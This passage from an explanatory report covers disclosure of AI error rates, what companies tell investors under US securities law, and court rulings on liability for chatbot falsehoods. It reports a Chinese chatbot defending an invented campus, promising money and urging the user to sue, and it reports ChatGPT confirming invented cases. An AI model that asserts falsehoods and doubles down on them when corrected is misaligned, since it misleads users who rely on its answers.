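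Firms need to report severity separately because a single error rate gives every error the same weight. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a summary of a medical consultation. Falsely reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while falsely reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably wouldn't. The medical software company Abridge has published guidelines for grading each claim in a clinical note by how well the transcript supports it, from direct support to contradiction, and for grading the severity of unsupported claims as minimal, moderate or major. An insurer could use the same two scales with its policy documents in place of the transcript.

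Few customers will read the whole table, so when someone asks about a home they rent to guests, Marlow should show the relevant error rate next to the answer: "About one in eleven of our answers on this subject was wrong in our last test. Please check with an adviser before you rely on it." A link to the adviser would make the warning easier to act on.

People affected by a decision need a different disclosure. A lender that refuses a loan should tell the applicant that it used a scoring system, which facts counted most against them, and whether the system had little data on people in their situation. It should also name someone who can correct the data and reconsider the decision. This would go beyond what US credit law requires, but the lender should already have the information if it has tested its system separately for each group of applicants.

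### Cost, false precision and legal exposure

Marlow's test would cost $10,000 if each of its two specialists spent three minutes on each answer, for a total of 200 hours at $50 an hour. An insurer can afford that, and it needs the results anyway to decide which questions the chatbot should answer. A small shop could have one person check 200 answers in ten hours. If four were wrong, it could report an error rate of 2%, with an interval of about 0.8–5%. That estimate is imprecise, but it gives customers more information than a general warning.

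The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Marlow's interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If its specialists missed a fifth of the errors and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 2.9% instead of 2.3%. The rate could also change as soon as the company updates its model. Customers may compare the 2.3% with another insurer's 1% without noticing that the other insurer counts only severe errors, or counts claims instead of answers. Dates, definitions and plain counts reduce these problems, and the Pieces settlement requires much the same for any metric Pieces advertises. If a firm has changed its system and not yet retested it, it should withdraw the old number.

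Lawyers are likely to worry most that a customer who lost money could use a published error rate in court as proof that the firm knew its system made mistakes. The customer's case is easier if the firm names homes rented to guests as a weak area but still lets the chatbot answer questions about them. But the disclosure also shows that the customer had a specific warning, and courts have given warnings different weight in different cases. Keeping internal test results from customers doesn't guarantee that they stay private, since they may come out in a lawsuit.

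US enforcement also gives firms a reason not to publish accuracy figures. Workado and Pieces got into trouble over numbers they had published, while a competitor that had never measured its errors would have had no number for a regulator to challenge. If publishing is voluntary, firms with good results will do it more often than firms with bad ones, so customers will learn least about the least accurate systems. The EU avoids this problem for high-risk systems by requiring every developer of one to provide an accuracy figure, starting in December 2027.

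## What companies tell investors

US securities law requires publicly traded companies to disclose their most significant risks. A company may therefore have to tell investors about its AI system's errors even if it gives customers no accuracy figure. But this duty covers only risks that matter to investors, so a system can mislead thousands of customers without the company having to tell shareholders.

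### When an error rate is material

The Supreme Court held in *TSC v. Northway* that information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may or may not happen, it held in *Basic v. Levinson* that courts should consider both the probability and the size of the effect. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that companies apply these tests to AI failures.

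Suppose Marlow, the invented home insurer, is a listed company and its chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year. In its test, nine answers in 2,000 could have cost a customer money, which implies about 900 such answers a year. If Marlow pays $500 to correct each one, the total is $450,000, and few investors would care about that because it is only 0.9% of an annual profit of $50 million.

Suppose a listed lender has $10 billion in loans and a scoring system that predicts a default rate of 3%. If the actual rate is 4% and the lender loses 60% of the value of each defaulted loan, an error of only one percentage point means an additional loss of $60 million. If the lender's annual profit is $150 million, that loss is 40% of profit and clearly material.

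Because neither calculation includes losses that customers bear themselves, disclosure to investors is a poor substitute for disclosure to customers. If Marlow refused to compensate anyone, its wrong answers would cost it less and become even less material, at least until they led to lawsuits or lost business.

### Warnings about risks that have already happened

Listed US companies file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. One section describes the risk factors, which are the most significant risks to the company or its shares. A false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC enforcement, lawsuits from investors or criminal charges.

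Investors can't usually sue for fraud just because a company said nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule against misleading statements covers half-truths (statements that mislead because of what they leave out) but not pure omissions.

A company can tell a half-truth by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook warned investors that someone could misuse its users' data, and shareholders alleged that it already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let that claim proceed. The lender in the example could face a similar claim if it wrote that its system "may" underestimate defaults after its own tests had shown that the system did.

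Companies have some legal protection for forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings. Boilerplate isn't enough, according to *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) in The Pomerantz Monitor, a newsletter from a law firm that represents investors. The article adds that a warning repeated unchanged every year may suggest that the risk has already materialised.

### The SEC's position

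The SEC has no AI-specific disclosure rules for listed companies, so the general rules apply. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) describes two non-binding documents. In June 2024, SEC staff said they would consider whether a company's AI disclosures reflected its own risks and whether it had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on operations and consumers.

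The agency can still enforce the general rules. On October 30, 2026, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said it was examining AI companies' disclosures, as Prentice (2026) reported in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. His main concern was whether material information was accurate. The interview took place amid worries about an AI bubble, and the article names no company under examination, so the effort may have little to do with hallucination. In a 2024 case, two investment advisers agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their own use of AI, a practice known as AI washing.

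New disclosure rules look unlikely. The SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K, its main set of disclosure requirements, and wants to remove those that burden companies without meaningfully helping investors, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. In May the SEC (2026) also proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rules, arguing that disclosure duties shouldn't in practice dictate how companies behave.

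### What the filings contain

The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk factors of their 10-K filings rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). The study searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot".

The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two unrelated to AI. They didn't measure how many relevant passages the search missed. The search would miss a lender that warned about its "credit models" without using any of the search terms, so the figures may understate warnings about older scoring systems.

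Researchers analysed 444 sentences from AI risk warnings in the 2024 filings of 50 companies: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies picked at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but didn't describe it as part of their business. Legal risks took up the most space, averaging 11 sentences per filing, followed by competitive risks at eight. Companies outside the technology sector disclosed technical limits, such as bias and opacity, more often than the technology giants did. The giants tended to blame third parties for problems, for example by citing faulty datasets or misuse of their models.

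Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in all three groups, though they didn't measure how common it was. Meta wrote that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services", which almost any company could say. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, was more specific. It said that people often can't see how AI turns inputs into outputs, and that neither its sponsor nor its portfolio companies "can fully validate this process and its accuracy".

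Even the Blackstone warning omits how often the systems are wrong and how much money depends on them. The lender in the example could write: "Our scoring system underestimated defaults by one percentage point this year, which cost us about $60 million. It has little data on self-employed borrowers, who hold $400 million of our loans." An investor could use those figures to estimate future losses.

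Large companies are more likely to mention AI, but few discuss wrong answers. The Pomerantz Monitor describes an analysis by the Conference Board, a think tank, and two partners. By August 2025, nearly three quarters of S&P 500 companies had listed AI as a material risk, but only a handful specifically addressed the consequences of unreliable or erroneous AI content. In its 10-K for 2025, Tempus AI, a health care company, listed accuracy and bias among the possible problems with AI output.

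The low number isn't proof that companies are hiding errors, because many may use AI only for work where mistakes do them little harm. Lawyers and regulators may also have
 paid more attention to exaggerated claims about AI, known as AI washing, than to error rates. AI washing is a central theme of Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington's (2026) survey of 2025–26 filings in *Market Trends 2025/26*. They advise companies to define their AI terms, keep their statements consistent and, where it is material, describe how they validate their systems.

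A longer list of risks isn't necessarily more informative. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing contains about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. One of the risks is that the company's own technology could endanger humanity. An investor who wants to know how often Claude gives customers false answers still needs a measured rate.

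### Board oversight

Investors can also look for disclosures that a company's directors oversee its use of AI. Two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, ISS and Glass Lewis, have counted the companies that make them. ISS found 245 among more than 3,000 US companies, or about 8%, as Morrison (2026) reports in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*. Glass Lewis found such disclosures at 54% of the S&P 100, a group of very large companies, according to Wenger in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*.

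Company size probably explains most of the gap. If both firms counted in the same way and the ISS sample included the whole S&P 100, 54 of the 245 companies that disclosed oversight were in the S&P 100, and less than 7% of the other companies in the sample disclosed any.

Glass Lewis also found that 45% of the S&P 100 disclosed an AI policy, 28% disclosed both a policy and board oversight, and 29% disclosed neither. Meta, for example, assigns oversight to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, and Lockheed Martin assigns parts of it to three committees. These disclosures show who is formally responsible for AI, but not whether directors ever see an error rate.

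### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders who want more information can request a vote at the annual meeting on whether the company should publish a report. In 2025, nine of 29 technology-related proposals dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI, compared with nine of 36 in 2024. Several were on Meta's ballot. Wenger's examples include requests for reports on the oversight of AI data usage and on the risk of deepfakes in child exploitation. Neither of these requests covers how often Meta's systems produce false statements.

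Meta's board responded to the proposals in its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the meeting, but the company said little else there about its oversight of AI. Several proposals had strong support from shareholders unaffiliated with the company, but this was not apparent from the overall results because some Meta shares carry more votes than others. For example, if insiders hold 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal, it gets only 20% overall even when half of the other votes are in favour.

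Shareholders may soon find it harder to make such requests. In September the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy materials. The agency argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and intrudes on state law. But no state requires boards to publish the proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Without the rule, a company could generally leave out a request for its chatbot's error rate unless state law or its own bylaws required it to include the request.

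### When records and public statements disagree

New AI laws require companies to produce reports for regulators and customers, and investors can compare these reports with what executives say in public. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns that a mismatch could expose a company to liability under both the AI law and securities or consumer law.

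The main example is Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but reporting rules required it to tell regulators what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed. The court found that the differences between Cruise's public statements and the regulatory record were enough to support allegations that the statements were false and that the company had the state of mind required for fraud. It didn't decide whether Cruise had committed fraud.

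The court also ruled that investors could sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition in an engineering standard, but not over the phrase "fully driverless". A reasonable person would take that phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

Accuracy figures could create the same problem. Suppose a company states in its EU instructions that its sepsis model has an AUC of 0.75 for admitted patients, while its chief executive tells investors that the model is "highly accurate for every patient". Investors could test that claim against the figure in the instructions. A company could also mislead investors by quoting an error rate per claim as if it were the rate per answer.

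Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because it is harder to test against a standard. This may reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but it also gives investors less information. A company could instead publish the same figure everywhere, with its definition and date.

The number of lawsuits is still small. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, 129% more than in 2023 but only 7% more than in 2024. In October 2025, before the full-year figure was available, Strauss and colleagues described the growth as almost exponential.

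### Reporting AI incidents like cyberattacks

Investors may learn of a system failure too late if it is disclosed only in the annual report. Companies announce certain important events sooner, on Form 8-K. Since 2023, Item 1.05 of that form has required them to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A companion rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires them to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

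Strauss and colleagues propose similar rules for AI. A company would have to report an AI failure that materially affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an error that requires the company to compensate or otherwise help customers, and the sudden loss of another firm's model that a product depends on. A change to a model wouldn't by itself require a report.

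To support the proposal, the study collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model, GPT-5 nano, classified about two thirds of those with usable text as positive in tone, and risks rarely appeared. Many companies used a voluntary catch-all category, which suggests they weren't sure where AI news belonged. But the study doesn't show how many material failures went unreported. Most of the filings could be positive because companies had more deals than failures to announce.

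The strongest opposition so far concerns the cyber rules on which the proposal is based. In April 2026, five trade associations, including the American Bankers Association, asked the SEC to rescind or significantly narrow Item 106 and Item 1.05. According to freewritings.law, they argue that Item 106 gives one risk too much weight by setting a separate requirement for it. The same objection would apply to an AI section in the annual report. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* mentions another concern, that describing cyber policies and governance can shame companies into changing their practices. Strauss and colleagues would welcome this pressure, since they want disclosure to improve how companies manage AI.

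The start of an AI failure is also harder to identify. A cyberattack may have a clear date, but a lender might need years of repayment records to discover that its scores were wrong. Strauss and colleagues suggest that a company should consider whether it has something to report when measures such as loan approval rates or losses change unusually. This would help only if the company measured them reliably, since small monthly samples can miss even a doubling of the error rate.

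The SEC could start with guidance, which Strauss and colleagues also recommend. It wouldn't bind companies, but it could give examples of material AI failures and explain where to report them under the existing rules. The agency did this with cybersecurity, publishing guidance in 2011 and adopting the incident rule 12 years later.

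## Who bears the loss when a false output causes harm

A false answer can cost someone money or damage their reputation without mattering to shareholders. That person bears the loss unless the law, a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else. Courts in several countries have ruled on such claims, mostly by applying old rules on negligence and defamation. A firm's customers have different claims from strangers its system describes, and the results have differed too.

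### Claims by customers and users

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

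In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's false answer as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a claimant to show that the firm owed them a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule, but the tribunal reasoned that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the tickets plus interest and fees.

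Although the tribunal applied a negligence test, it needed little evidence that Air Canada had been careless. The airline provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision mentions no tests or other precautions. A firm that had measured its chatbot's accuracy could at least have offered the results as evidence. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm commentary, notes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI. This uncertainty probably doesn't affect the reasoning, since the tribunal treated chatbots and static web pages alike.

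A Chinese student lost a claim against the developer of a chatbot. In June 2025 he asked the chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he corrected it, it generated replies defending its answer, promising him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the answer was wrong, and suggesting that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. The court dismissed the claim around the turn of the year, and neither side appealed.

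Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* sets out the court's reasons. AI isn't a legal person, so the chatbot's promise didn't bind the developer. A chatbot is a service rather than a product, so strict product liability doesn't apply and the student had to prove fault. The developer wasn't at fault because it had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken measures against hallucination. The student also hadn't shown any actual harm.

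The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money as a result, whereas the student spotted the mistake during the conversation. The student would have had a stronger case if he had paid for a trip to the nonexistent campus, but he would still have had to prove the developer was at fault. That is hard for a user because the developer holds the records of its tests and safeguards.

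In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions under which liability for harm caused by AI generally depends on fault. The opinions guide judges but don't create new law. *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (Zhao) says the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with excessive liability. Judges should consider the system's autonomy, transparency and risks, the steps taken to prevent harm, and how far the parties could foresee and control the risks. In copyright disputes, a developer may have to produce its training records. A similar duty to produce test results would help users who have to prove fault when a false answer harms them.

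The EU is moving the other way for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not fault. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

### Claims by people the output describes

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the group and embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

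Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, lists three independent reasons for the ruling. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters. Walters also didn't show that OpenAI was negligent or that it acted with "actual malice", the higher standard for public figures. He couldn't show recoverable damages either, and according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he had admitted under questioning that the output hadn't harmed him.

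Warnings helped OpenAI in two ways. The judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it can be inaccurate, as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), and this affected what a reasonable reader would have believed. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn also used the warnings and the company's work on reducing hallucination to argue that it hadn't been negligent, and they report that the judge adopted all their arguments. But each of the three reasons was enough on its own to defeat the claim, so the ruling leaves open whether warnings would have protected OpenAI if a less cautious reader had believed the accusation and Walters had lost his job.

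Another American case may test this. In July 2026 Google lost a bid to end a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI tools, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck's unusual theory for proving actual malice relies on a chatbot's alleged statements against Google, according to *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026). The obvious weakness is that a chatbot's account of what Google knew could itself be a hallucination.

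German courts have been stricter. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop spreading a claim by its chatbot, Grok, that the campaign group Campact got much of its money from the federal government. xAI offered no evidence for the claim. The order, LG Hamburg (2025), held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account on the social network X. It also counted against xAI that Grok had described its statements as based on facts, because the court expected this to make users trust them more. By contrast, warnings had helped OpenAI in its case.

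A Munich court gave fuller reasons in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed a publishing house's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google then displayed an AI Overview stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The overview connected the publisher with other companies and their subscription traps, although none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

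Google argued that its AI Overview only summarised other people's pages and that users could check the links. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it combined and evaluated the pages in new words and added claims they didn't contain. People who make a false statement are normally liable even if readers could have disproved it with more research. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It also pointed out that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made.

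The court didn't need to decide whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. By the time of the ruling, the overview had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still granted an injunction because Google couldn't rule out that the old claims would reappear. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

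In September 2026 a court in Aachen followed the Munich court in a case about AI Mode, another Google search feature. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that a doctor found AI Mode attributing another former professor's suspension and criminal conviction to him. He told Google the same day, but it declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter. He obtained an injunction less than four weeks after first seeing the text. The court reasoned that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That is optimistic, given that ChatGPT confirmed its own invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a better check.

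Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews, though in a trademark case. A perfume brand objected to overviews that named cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to the sellers. The court found that users would see the text as search information from other websites, not as Google's own advertising. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) considers this view closer to how European law has long treated search engines. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two rulings needn't conflict, because the Berlin texts largely stayed within the search results and the Munich text went beyond them. If so, a search engine that hallucinates is more likely to lose the legal protection it has for only passing on what others wrote.

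### Warnings, fault and harm

The table compares the four main rulings.

| Case | Who complained | Did a warning or link protect the firm? | Did the claimant need to show fault? | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Customer | No, the link didn't | Yes | C$650.88 | Compensation |
| Hangzhou | User | Yes, together with safeguards | Yes | None shown | Claim failed |
| Walters | Person described | Yes, in part | Yes | None, by his own admission | Claim failed |
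| Munich | Company described | No, the links didn't | No | Damage to reputation | Injunction |

A prominent warning might have changed the Munich result, since the court noted that the overview did not indicate it might be unreliable. In the Georgia case, the warning reached the journalist but not Walters, and it helped OpenAI by making the accusation less believable. Courts should therefore ask whether readers discounted what they read, since the experiments on warnings suggest that many people don't, even when warned.

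The difference over fault is smaller than it looks because the Munich publisher sought an order to stop, not money. German law grants such an order without proof of fault, but generally requires fault for damages. Google could have to pay up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, but the publisher received nothing for any sales it had lost. Fault was part of the test in the three cases where the claimant wanted money.

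The Munich court also required Google to provide evidence for the factual claims that seriously damaged the publisher's reputation, and a few anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. For a less damaging claim, that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, the publisher had to show that it was false. It didn't, so that part of its case failed.

Moffatt sued a deployer, and it didn't matter who had built the chatbot. OpenAI, xAI and Google were all running their own systems, so the rulings in their cases don't settle who is liable when the developer and deployer are different firms. If the chatbot of Marlow, the invented insurer, falsely accused a plumber of fraud, the plumber could probably sue Marlow under the Munich court's reasoning, because Marlow presented the answer as its own. It's much less clear whether he could also sue the developer, which may never have seen the conversation.

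### Professional work

Professionals who use AI remain responsible for checking what they submit. In October 2025 it emerged that Deloitte's Australian firm had cited papers and a court ruling that did not exist in a report for the government. The firm issued a corrected version without 14 of the 141 references and refunded part of its fee, according to 정's Korean column.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited six invented cases. *When AI Gets It Wrong* (Cybersecurity Law & Strategy, 2026) emphasises that the court objected to the lawyers' failure to check the output, not to their use of AI. Judges have since sanctioned lawyers in hundreds of cases. Such a penalty may deter other lawyers, but it doesn't compensate an opponent who spent hours looking for cases that don't exist.

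Other countries are considering or adopting similar rules. In March, South Korea's court administrators proposed that people who submit false AI material could have to pay litigation costs, and that courts could record the conduct in judgments and refer lawyers for discipline. The Chinese opinions require anyone who uses AI to prepare a court filing to disclose it and to verify the laws and cases the filing cites.

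A person's approval isn't a defence if they didn't read the output. 정 warns that having staff only click "approve" can make a breach of duty more obvious, because it leaves a record of a review that never really happened. To defend itself, a firm needs to show what the system generated, who compared it with which source, and what they changed or rejected.

### Contracts and insurance

A deployer that compensates its customers may be unable to recover that money from its supplier. Many AI vendors' contracts disclaim accuracy and limit liability, according to Cybersecurity Law & Strategy, so the business that uses the output often bears the full risk. Suppose Marlow pays customers $450,000 for wrong answers, and its contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, which are $60,000. Even if the developer was entirely at fault, Marlow would bear at least $390,000. A large buyer may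 be able to negotiate a higher cap or a promise to meet an agreed accuracy level, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

A deployer can also try to limit its liability to customers by contract. Air Canada said that the terms of its tariff protected it, but never gave the tribunal a copy. The tribunal therefore found the defence unproven and didn't decide whether such terms could limit liability.

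Insurance may not cover losses from AI errors. Courts have rarely interpreted the relevant terms in cyber, crime and professional liability policies, so whether these policies cover such losses is unsettled. In April 2026 Cybersecurity Law & Strategy predicted that policies would start excluding losses arising from the use of AI, and by July Claims Journal was reporting growing interest in such exclusions. A broad exclusion could remove cover that a firm has had for years. For example, a policy might cover a consultant who misreads a contract, but not one who relies on an inaccurate AI summary of it. A firm should ask its insurer how the policy treats AI output before changing how its staff work.

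### Whether liability encourages disclosure

There is little direct evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes firms more open about errors, but general warnings helped both OpenAI and the Chinese developer in their cases. OpenAI's open acknowledgement that ChatGPT can be wrong didn't prove that it knew the statement about Walters was false, though firms may still fear that admitting to errors will count as a confession.

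Measuring an error rate is legally riskier for a firm than not measuring it, because a misled customer could use the result as evidence that the firm knew of the problem. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing. But a firm that doesn't test also has trouble proving that it took care, as Air Canada had trouble doing. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, advises AI providers to keep logs of incidents and copies of every version of their warnings to show a court what they did. Keeping such records could lead firms to measure more without publishing anything.

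Courts are clearer about errors that a company leaves uncorrected after a complaint. The German courts counted Google's failure to correct reported errors against it. Under the Chinese opinions, a provider may be liable if it doesn't act promptly after proper notice of output that violates someone's personality rights, which include reputation. Ignoring complaints is therefore legally risky, but a firm can correct each reported error without telling other customers about it.

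Most errors never lead to a claim, which weakens all of these incentives. Moffatt first requested a refund 15 months before being awarded C$650.88, and many people would have given up. If 900 Marlow customers a year each lose $500 and only one in 20 makes a successful claim, Marlow pays $22,500 and its customers bear the other $427,500. Liability on this scale gives a company some reason to add a warning and answer complaints, but little reason to publish its error rate.
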